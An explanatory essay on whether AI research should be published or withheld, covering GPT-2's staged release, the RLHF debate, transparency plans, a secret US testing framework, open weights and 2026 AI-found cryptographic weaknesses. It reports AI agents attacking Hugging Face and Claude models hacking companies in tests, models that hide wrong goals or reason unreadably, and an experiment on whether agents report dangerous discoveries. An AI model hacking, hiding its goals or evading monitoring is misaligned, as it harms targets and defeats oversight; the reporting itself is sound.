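OpenAI staged its release of GPT-2 in 2019 partly because it feared people would use the model to write fake news. In August, before OpenAI had released the largest version, two recent graduates of Brown University published a model of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released its largest version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A developer evidently cannot hold back a model for long if others can afford to reproduce it. The case is weaker evidence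 about whether staged release would help with a dangerous model, because GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless.

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and let customers use it over the internet. Wasil and colleagues cite research suggesting that the release still helped others build similar models, because it attracted publicity, revealed some of the methods and led people to write free tools.

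In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, announced that it would keep its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. MIRI worried that its work might help people build dangerous AI sooner, and it wanted its researchers to be able to follow an idea without first asking whether it would be safe to publish. Two years later MIRI said that its private research had largely failed, and it has since turned mainly to policy and public communication.

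Secrecy may have had little to do with this failure, since the problems were very hard. But outsiders could not correct the work while it was under way, and they can learn little from the failure because its details remain private.

### Did work on human feedback speed up AI?

The longest dispute over safety research with commercial uses concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards AI that does what people want. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with this method. Two months later the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and some safety researchers thought their field had helped start a commercial race.

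Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers need to build a basic solution before they can study how it fails, and that several more ambitious proposals use the same components. He also thought the commercial effect was small, because training a model to imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well and other developers would eventually have adopted human feedback. If they had adopted it later, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly when they noticed. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

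One critic replied that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that this added about $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved, and that a free chat window was much easier to use than earlier products. He thought a model trained on examples of good conversations would have caused about as much excitement.

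The disagreement was partly about what counted as investment. The critic estimated total spending on AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, and thought such an increase might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought each of these dollars sped up advanced AI three to five times as much as the average dollar spent on AI, which would bring it forward by three to ten weeks. Christiano estimated that the whole ChatGPT release, including effects other than investment, brought it forward by one to four weeks.

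Christiano and his critic had little evidence. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and one trained with the full human-feedback method. Christiano cited comparisons in which the second was modestly better, but the two may have differed in other ways. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that threatened some of its users. The critic took this as evidence that simpler training could not produce a usable product, but relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

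Another commenter objected to Christiano's defence on the grounds that if other developers would have invented the method anyway, his work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters a great deal. But that applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so the net effect depends on whether safety researchers or commercial developers made better use of the time they gained.

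Nobody can know what would have happened without the research. The critic's best evidence that rediscovery would have been slow was that the only other company with a similar programme was Anthropic, much of whose staff had come from OpenAI. But both sides estimate the effect in days or weeks, a small harm that is justified only if the research made later models noticeably safer.

The dispute is about doing the research and selling products that use it, as well as publishing it. OpenAI described the method in papers, which made it easier to copy. If it had kept the papers secret and still launched ChatGPT, rivals would have known that something similar worked and would have had a strong commercial reason to find it. A laboratory that wants to keep a useful safety method from speeding up its rivals may have to keep it out of its products too, which would stop the method from protecting anyone.

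### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. Understanding a model better may help someone improve it, so this work raises the same worry. In 2022, for example, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a model that detect a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. Later that year, the designers of H3, an alternative to the standard design for language models, used a test based on induction heads to identify what earlier alternatives could not do.

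This is a clear case of safety research contributing to model design. It does not show how much sooner H3 appeared as a result, or that H3 sped up the development of the most capable models. Interpretability findings usually describe how an existing model works, and developers have to do much more work to turn that description into a better model. Human feedback needed less adaptation because it was already a training method.

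### Outside checking and adoption by rivals

Openness lets outsiders find mistakes that a company's own staff have missed or would rather not mention. In 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the risk of people losing control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes how secrecy limited the exercise. METR had to make each question's connection to the risk obvious. It could ask whether models reasoned in a form that people cannot read (all four companies said no), but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. It therefore had little chance of discovering a danger it had not already thought of.

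The companies could also redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the information. Once the group could talk to other experts, they raised considerations it had missed.

Published test results may also describe a model running under different safeguards from those a company uses internally. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI that companies often run their strongest models internally with safeguards off. OpenAI acknowledged deliberately leaving safeguards off in the test from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. Testers may need to turn safeguards off to measure what a model can do, but someone who reads only about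 the public version will not learn how the company controls the internal one.

Publication also lets rivals adopt a safety method. If one company invents a better way of detecting deception and keeps it to itself as a selling point, it doesn't protect people who use other companies' models. Wasil and colleagues worry that indiscriminate sharing helps incautious developers most. If a method only makes models safer, helping those developers is a benefit, because they need it most. They may still decline to use it if it costs money or slows their models down.

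### The case against building advanced AI in secret

Public knowledge matters most if a company is about to build something far more powerful than existing models. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, considered this possibility in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI (artificial general intelligence), he meant a system at least as good as the best people at every kind of intellectual work. He guessed that companies already kept new abilities secret for about three to nine months. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep their system secret for longer while they used it to build stronger ones, because they would fear public alarm, faster competition and government intervention.

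A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was safe. Kokotajlo worries mainly about a system that has acquired the wrong goals and tries to hide them. Rushed people with a stake in the project are likely to miss at least one such failure, and one could cause a catastrophe. Even if the system did what its makers wanted, they could use it to gain enormous power over everyone else.

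Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make matters worse by intensifying the race. He changed his mind because he came to believe rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and the Chinese government will learn about the project even if the American public does not. He also stopped thinking of openness as a single scale, since a company can tell the public what its systems can do without giving anyone the model weights.

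He wants companies to publish their best internal test scores and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. He also wants them to publish a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and to let employees criticise it in public without asking permission. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the system.

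These measures would help competitors too. Other developers would learn from a high score that an ability is achievable, and could more easily raise money to pursue it. Outside users could also train their own models on the answers they get. China's government might already know most of this through spying, but American companies are probably worse at spying on each other than the Soviet Union was at spying on Los Alamos. Kokotajlo admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks people exaggerate this harm. He is less confident in his list of measures than in his argument against secrecy.

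### Letting rivals see each other's research

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published Kokotajlo's essay, took the idea much further. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's new plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China would regulate the most advanced AI development together, and each would need to check that the other was complying.

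*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the plan, recommends "total research transparency". Companies would do their research in special data centres monitored by both governments. Anyone who asked could see the code, the experiments and the models' written reasoning, and outsiders could pay to run their own experiments on unfinished models. The weights and some of the training data would stay in a database that nobody, including the companies' own researchers, could read directly.

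To protect the weights, the data centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a thief using the whole connection would need nearly 12 days to copy a one-terabyte file. The data centres would also copy everything they sent out to a public database. This would help people notice a theft, but it would also let anyone download any parts of the weights that had been hidden in ordinary-looking data.

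The AI Futures Project expects this openness to change what companies work on. At present, a company might develop a model that reasons in a form people cannot read, for fear that a rival will do so first. If companies could see each other's work, they would not have to guess whether a rival was doing this. A company that made its models harder to monitor would also gain no lasting advantage, since its rivals could copy the method immediately.

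Transparency on this scale would also spread capabilities, as the plan acknowledges. It gives very rough estimates of how much progress in algorithms (the methods for building and training models) would leak under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share that leaks |
|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | About 67% |
| Researchers work inside a guarded site but can go home, and auditors publish redacted reports | About 47% |
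| Researchers cannot leave the site or communicate with anyone outside | About 14% |

The AI Futures Project's staff are not security experts, and it invites people who are to improve on these figures. If the figures are roughly right, ordinary secrecy prevents less spread than one might expect, because researchers can remember an idea and take it home. Moving from a guarded site to full openness would add about 20 percentage points to the share that spreads. Confining the researchers would raise the share that stays secret from about 53% to about 86%, but the public would then have to trust the few auditors inside.

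The plan addresses the remaining leak mainly by having both governments limit the development of new algorithms, so that there would be fewer to steal. This works only if the governments reach an agreement and keep to it. A company or country that opened its research alone, while others kept racing, would give away its methods and get no restraint in return. The objection that transparency spreads capability is therefore much stronger against acting alone than against the joint plan.

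In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one critic would prefer the opposite policy of keeping all insights inside OpenAI, arguing that a field advances more slowly when people do not share their ideas. This might slow AI down, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking OpenAI's work. The plan acknowledges, however, that if companies had to publish every result, they might avoid research likely to embarrass them, such as tests for misbehaviour.

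Cotra, who works at METR, thinks total transparency would make AI much easier to govern. Outsiders could follow up any clue without first explaining why it mattered. Rules could be simpler because experts from competing companies could see whether a developer was breaking them. But she calls it "a very tall order", since powerful companies would have to give up extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside audits, and wants auditors to work inside the companies. She also warns that anything short of full transparency will make it harder to know whether people can trust these systems.

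### What developers disclose in 2026

Developers now publish much less than either proposal asks for. The leading American companies publish selected safety research and usually release a system card with each major model, which describes the model's abilities, its known faults and some of their safety tests. They withhold most details of training and usually the weights of their strongest models. They also withhold many of the questions and thresholds they use to test whether a model can help with weapons. They share some of this information with government testers or outside evaluators under confidentiality agreements.

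The law leaves AI developers a lot of discretion over what they publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessment of those risks when they release a new frontier model (one at or near the limit of current ability). They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but the public has no right to see these.

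Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could check a redaction later. But the exemption for trade secrets can cover the training details METR wanted to ask about, so a company can obey the law and still prevent outsiders from checking its main claims.

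The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI works in a similar way. Companies that sign it give regulators a detailed report on each model that could pose serious risks. The companies also publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks, but they may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

### The American government's secret framework

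The American government has been more secretive about its own tests. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

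Agencies finished the framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline. Officials would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued for its release, objecting in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the public did not know which companies were taking part or what legal authority the government was relying on.

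The government soon handed over 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration refused to produce key documents later that autumn, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

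Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. If they published their hacking tests, developers could train models to pass or fail them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses the government worries about. A developer might also keep its model's score just below a published threshold. But a list of participating companies, the legal basis for the reviews and the steps for challenging a decision would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts the classified American process with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public.

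Secrecy may also make it hard for the developers under review to contest findings they cannot see. Another law firm's publication, WSGR Data Advisor (2026), notes that the government will share its assessments with them only "as appropriate". Smaller developers may be at a further disadvantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework.

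The government may also be publishing less about the models it tests. A letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Budd, a Republican, supports the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. The centre's public reports on DeepSeek's models had warned businesses about security weaknesses, which a classified report could not have done. In a court filing, Protect Democracy (2026) cites a similar argument from Jake Taylor, who helped establish the centre and wants the government to create public, standardised testing tools.

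### Releasing the weights

After releasing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, a developer cannot withdraw it or fix faults in copies people already have. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that built-in safeguards give little protection because users can cheaply retrain the model to remove them, and even well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licences do not help much either. Researchers allegedly adapted one of Meta's open models for the Chinese military, although its licence prohibited military use.

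People who favour open weights reply that outside researchers can study such a model's internal workings, which a company's paid service normally hides, and so may find dangers that the developer's own testers missed. They also argue that open weights let countries and small companies use AI without depending on a few American suppliers, which limits those suppliers' power, and that defenders can use the models too. Fortune reported that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because the safeguards on American models got in the way.

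These benefits are large for most models, and Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open but restrict access more as the danger increases. If a model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but was still useful to science, only approved researchers could download its weights, through an application process much like the one for medical data. Others could experiment in a "sandbox", a controlled system that lets them use the model without copying its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

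Model weights are much more likely to leak through approved downloads than from a sandbox. Suppose 1,000 approved researchers hold copies of the weights, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a year, the rate assumed in the earlier example. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 63%, and a single leak could put the model in anyone's hands. A sandbox gives researchers access without giving them copies, so it is safer for a model whose release would be a disaster. However, it also lets the developer control what researchers can examine.

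Before releasing an open model, a developer needs to test the version an attacker could make from it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and released the original after finding that even the retrained version did not reach the company's threshold for high risk. The test could not cover better retraining methods that somebody might invent later, but it was more relevant than a test of the model with its safeguards intact.

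Graded release also requires developers to agree on the grades. In May 2025 Anthropic said its Opus 4 model might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons. That same month DeepSeek updated R1, an open-weight model that beat Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks did not measure the danger Anthropic was worried about. But if one company restricts a model and another releases an equally dangerous one, an attacker can download the second. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, and no single developer can prevent it by being careful.

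## What should be done when an AI finds a dangerous result?

An AI model can produce a dangerous result during a routine test, before its developer has decided whom to tell. This happened in cryptography in the second half of 2026. Anthropic published one set of findings in full, while Anthropic and OpenAI kept another set secret and told the American government.

### What it means to break a cipher

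A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Breaking a cipher means finding a way to read messages without the key that takes far less work than trying every possible key. Cryptographers call a cipher broken even if the attack would still take a billion years instead of a trillion, so a broken cipher can still be safe to use.

The internet relies on two kinds of cryptography. With a symmetric cipher, such as AES, both sides share one secret key. Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on that key, and lets people sign messages so that others can check who sent them. The most common public-key systems are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which depend on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large primes, but if the primes are large enough, nobody has published a practical way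 to recover them from the product.

Someone who could reverse these calculations with little computing power could read private messages and bank traffic. They could also forge the signatures that computers use to check who made a software update. In 2012 researchers found that a spying program called Flame had spread by posing as a Microsoft update. Its makers had exploited a weakness in MD5, a component of older signatures, eight years after cryptographers published the first practical attack on it.

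Replacing a broken cipher does not protect messages that somebody has already recorded. A spy agency can store encrypted traffic now and read it when it has an attack. To plan for this danger, the cryptographer Michele Mosca adds the years the data must stay secret to the years the replacement will take. If medical records must stay private for 20 years and a hospital needs five years to change its systems, the old cipher must resist attack for 25 years.

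Mosca was thinking of quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large one could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, though nobody has yet built one big enough. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that cryptographers think even a quantum computer could not solve in a reasonable time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its first post-quantum standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, an attacker has to find the grid point nearest to a given position.

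### The published findings

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described two attacks that the company's researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so there was little reason to withhold them.

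The November findings were more sensitive because they concerned standards that governments and companies had begun to adopt. Unreleased Claude models had found a new quantum attack on the type of lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These lattices repeat an algebraic pattern, which makes the standards more efficient but gives attackers something to exploit. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the American government on 16 November and published the papers on 30 November.

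The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, gave its verdict the same day. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack falls "far short" of compromising the current standards. The attack is important because of how slowly the number of steps it needs grows as the lattices get larger. Suppose an attack took 2^n steps, where n measures the size of each repeating block. Doubling n from 256 to 512 would multiply the number of steps by 2^256, a number with 78 digits. The new attack is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the number of steps grows more like n^(log n). With base-2 logarithms, the same doubling would multiply the number of steps by only about 131,000.

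This slower growth does not help an attacker much against the real standards. The standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by using more blocks, which also increases the work the new attack needs. Even against the smallest versions, CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a 302-digit number. Older attacks need much less work, and even those are far beyond anyone's reach.

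CIRG advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less work. It also recommended choosing the highest security level that each application can support, combining ciphers based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that their owners can replace a cipher quickly. Cryptographers expect the attack to improve but don't know whether it will ever become practical.

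Publication clearly made sense here. The attack needs a machine that does not exist, and other cryptographers can now look for improvements before one is built. They can also build on Anthropic's three other papers, which strengthen the case for lattices without the repeating pattern. Open testing has removed weak candidates before. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived years of NIST's selection process, with about an hour of computation on a single processor core. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, open scrutiny exposes such weaknesses, and they are easiest to deal with before people depend on a system.

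### How the review group fed the rumours

The public learned that the findings existed before learning what they were. On 28 November *The Guardian* reported that AI companies were holding back cryptography findings that might upend internet security. Then the review group announced that it had formed to "review and help navigate cryptanalytic advances". On 29 November, in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, Otto (2026) noted that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break. Many people nevertheless took the formation of a group of 21 cryptographers as a sign that somebody had found one.

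Flerov had made a similar inference in 1942, when he noticed that articles on fission had vanished from foreign journals. Creating a new institution can also reveal a secret, because people ask why it is needed now. A standing panel that reviewed minor results every month would give away much less when it met to discuss a serious one.

The rumours were also partly right. Anthropic's lattice papers explained why cryptographers had been reading drafts, but the papers did not mention a second discovery.

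### The withheld findings

On 2 December the NSA urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It announced with American technology companies that one or more important cryptographic systems were weaker than people had believed. The price of bitcoin, which depends on digital signatures, fell sharply. Google and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, sped up their plans to change ciphers.

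Anthropic and OpenAI explained a little more in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and software makers cannot remove them by correcting a coding mistake. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The companies reported them to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

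Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the names of the affected systems, the methods they used and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government would say whether the weaknesses break any standard completely or only undermine some assumptions behind it. Without these details, people online speculated, including that banks were days away from being vulnerable.

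Many readers confused the two sets of findings, which differ in almost every respect:

| | Lattice papers | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | Structured lattices, including the type behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some cryptography now in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| How serious they are | Much slower than older attacks on the real standards | Undisclosed; the companies see no immediate threat |
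| Are the methods public? | Yes | No |
| Who heard before the public | Independent cryptographers and the American government | The American government |
| Advice to users | Keep moving to post-quantum standards | Move sooner |

Unusually, a defence against the withheld attack already exists. An engineer can install ML-KEM without knowing what is wrong with the system it replaces, much as a respirator protects people from a virus that nobody has identified. Publishing the attack would therefore help defenders less than publishing the genome of a new virus helps vaccine designers. This is the best reason to think the companies were right to withhold their methods.

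Withholding the names of the affected systems is harder to judge. Names would have helped a bank with thousands of systems decide which to change first and ended much of the speculation, but they would also have shown attackers where to look. Attackers can already infer something from the advice, since ML-KEM and ML-DSA replace public-key systems and leave symmetric ciphers like AES in place. They also now know that an AI model can find such weaknesses, which is very useful information for a rival laboratory that has not tried.

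Secrecy also makes it harder to check the companies' reassurance. Cryptographers had the lattice papers, so they could test the claim that the attack is impractical. But the public has to trust the companies and the government when they say the new standards are unaffected by the withheld findings. The joint statement named no independent reviewer. A few outside cryptographers could examine the findings under managed access while the details stay unpublished, as some did with the lattice papers for two weeks.

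Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems earlier. They had planned to take several years. Organisations with older equipment and fewer engineers will probably need much longer. A 2024 NIST draft plan would have allowed some uses of the older public-key systems until 2035.

### Did the NSA ask the companies to stop?

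VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that AI companies had been talking to the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to encryption. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

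A Reuters report of 7 December, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic paused in October, and Google's work had almost stopped in November.

According to the same sources, the NSA is considering three further restrictions. People in the AI industry would need American security clearances to do sensitive cryptographic work. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in ciphers. The NSA would also get a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

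The NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 8 December 2026). The public therefore has conflicting accounts from anonymous sources and an agency that rarely discusses its work. Even if the agency had made a narrow request about code-breaking, it could truthfully deny that it is slowing AI in general. In their statement, the two companies confirm that they consulted the government closely about disclosure but do not mention a pause.

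A pause in the search for weaknesses in ciphers leaves fewer attacks to steal. But the same researchers test the replacements, so if the best laboratories pause, they may also stop testing ML-KEM and ML-DSA just as the rest of the world adopts them. CIRG had urged the companies to share more of this work, including which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them. Even such a list would need care now, because if it left out only one major system, readers would guess that the companies had broken it.

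Clearances would create another problem because many cryptographers and AI company employees are not American. One of the Reuters sources said the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then bar them from reading it. The "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons could produce the same result. But cryptography is used far more widely, and the people who defend foreign banks and hospitals rely on much of the same mathematics as Americans.

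The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting America's. If the agency learns of a weakness first, it can use the weakness for spying before warning anyone, as it did for more than five years with the flaw behind EternalBlue. Its warning of 2 December suggests that it gave defence more weight this time, and VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than the companies expected. A rule that gives the NSA a first look should still set a deadline for telling defenders and let an agency without a spying mission object to delays.

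### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Reuters compares the proposals with the American government's failed attempt to control encryption in the 1990s. At the start of that decade, the law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies that wanted to sell encryption software abroad generally had to limit its keys to 40 bits, which gives about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher spent eight days trying keys on spare computers until he could read a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser.

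The controls did not keep stronger software inside the country. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after he released it in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. Supporters later printed the program's code in books, which they could legally export, and scanned the pages in Europe. The government promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials recover the keys to encrypted phone calls, but in 1994 Matt Blaze showed how users could evade that feature. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the export rules violated a cryptographer's right to free speech, and the government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000.

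The weakened software did harm long after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites and browsers still accepted export-strength keys, so an attacker could make them use keys that were easy to break.

This history is a warning about trying to confine mathematics within a country's borders, but it is an imperfect guide to 2026. The earlier rules restricted a defensive product that millions of people wanted and one programmer could write. The NSA's proposals would restrict the search for attacks, which currently seems to require unreleased models and a great deal of computing power. Only a few companies have both, so officials know whom to ask for a short delay. Such a delay is more achievable than it was for PGP, though it will become harder as more laboratories train comparable models.

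### What the disagreement depends on

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepts the government's authority over this research. He said on a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide that it should settle "who sees what when". His argument has some force, because a private company has no mandate to choose whether foreign spies, American spies or the public should learn of a weakness first. But it concerns only who should decide, and does not show that a long pause would be a good decision.

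Supporters of secrecy point out that it gives defenders time. Delaying attackers by a year while organisations replace their ciphers protects a year's worth of messages, even if the secret eventually gets out. The argument holds only if defenders use that year, so a public warning matters as much as keeping the methods secret.

Schneier's reasoning about fragile secrets favors disclosure, since other people will reproduce the results. Anthropic and OpenAI cite a related argument by Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign AI companies would do what American ones could not.

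Some of these positions are compatible. A government could decide who sees a result, as Altman wants, and still let the research continue, as Goldwasser wants. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how quickly others would rediscover the result and how quickly defenders could migrate under secrecy. Secrecy is worthwhile only if it delays attackers for longer than it delays defenders, so people who expect quick rediscovery and slow migration will favour disclosure.

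Historical evidence suggests that cryptographic secrets can last for years. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, devised a version of RSA in 1973, four years before three academics in America announced theirs. IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, about 16 years before academics published it. But few people outside governments worked on ciphers then, and they had no AI to help them.

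The evidence from 2026 points to faster rediscovery. Two companies separately found weaknesses "in recent months". They have not disclosed whether these were the same weaknesses or how far apart the discoveries were. That interval would be the best available measure of how long the secret might last. One Reuters source said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has already used up most of the lead.

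A model that is 90 days behind will not necessarily make the same discovery 90 days later, because its developer has to aim it at the problem and may need as much computing power as the American companies used. But the warning gives a rival a strong reason to try. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that build on a theoretical result from OpenAI, so some systems already face more than one AI-assisted line of attack.

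Migration looks slow by comparison. If Anthropic and OpenAI take until the end of June 2027, they will have needed almost seven months from the date of their statement, even though they know exactly what the danger is. If the attack stayed secret for only 90 days, attackers would have it before the two companies finished migrating, and long before most hospitals and governments did. Publishing the attack would still be a bad idea, because withholding it protects 90 days of traffic, provided that silence about the details does not make anyone migrate more slowly.

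That proviso may not hold. Organisations often ignore theoretical warnings, and the people who wrote Flame could still use a weakness in MD5 eight years after the weakness was published. A demonstration might persuade more executives to act. Announcing a date on which independent cryptographers will name the affected systems could create pressure without publishing an attack. Computer security researchers use the same threat against software makers, but their usual deadline of a month or two would be too short here because a cipher has so many users.

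### Project Glasswing

Anthropic took a different approach with its flaw-finding model, Mythos Preview, which it gave to partners in April 2026 under a programme called Project Glasswing. Defenders received the tool as well as particular results, so they could start repairs without waiting for Anthropic to search their code.

The partners had about four months before an open-weight Chinese model nearly matched Mythos Preview, and many fixes took longer than that. By 2 November, Anthropic knew of fixes for only about 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects, though maintainers do not always tell the finder when they fix a flaw.

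Glasswing suits software flaws because companies can patch them, but no patch can fix a weakness in the mathematics of a public-key cipher. Giving 50 companies a code-breaking model would create 50 more places from which somebody could steal an attack, without producing any patches. The companies need help replacing their ciphers. A model could help by finding every place where old cryptography is still in use, which would not require it to discover any new weakness.

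Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening the safeguards on their public and internal models so that the models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards will have to distinguish attacking a cipher from testing or replacing one, which can involve the same code. Safeguards have already hindered defenders, as when those on American models obstructed Hugging Face's response to an attack.

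### When the AI decides what to report

Companies can only make these choices if they know about the result. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested whether AI agents would tell them, and described the experiment in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November. They gave four models the role of an independent research agent that had made and verified a discovery. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

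Each prompt listed one main finding and two or three additional ones from mathematics, biology or physics. For each subject the experimenters used eight main findings, five of them dual-use, and kept the additional findings the same. They did not describe anything as dangerous or mention weapons or misuse, so the model had to recognise the danger itself. In one case, they told the model that it had proved a fast method of factoring large numbers, which would defeat RSA.

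The experimenters also told the agent that no human could make the discovery in a lifetime, that it had to report its progress to an organisation and could send no other message, and that such reports often leaked to the military.

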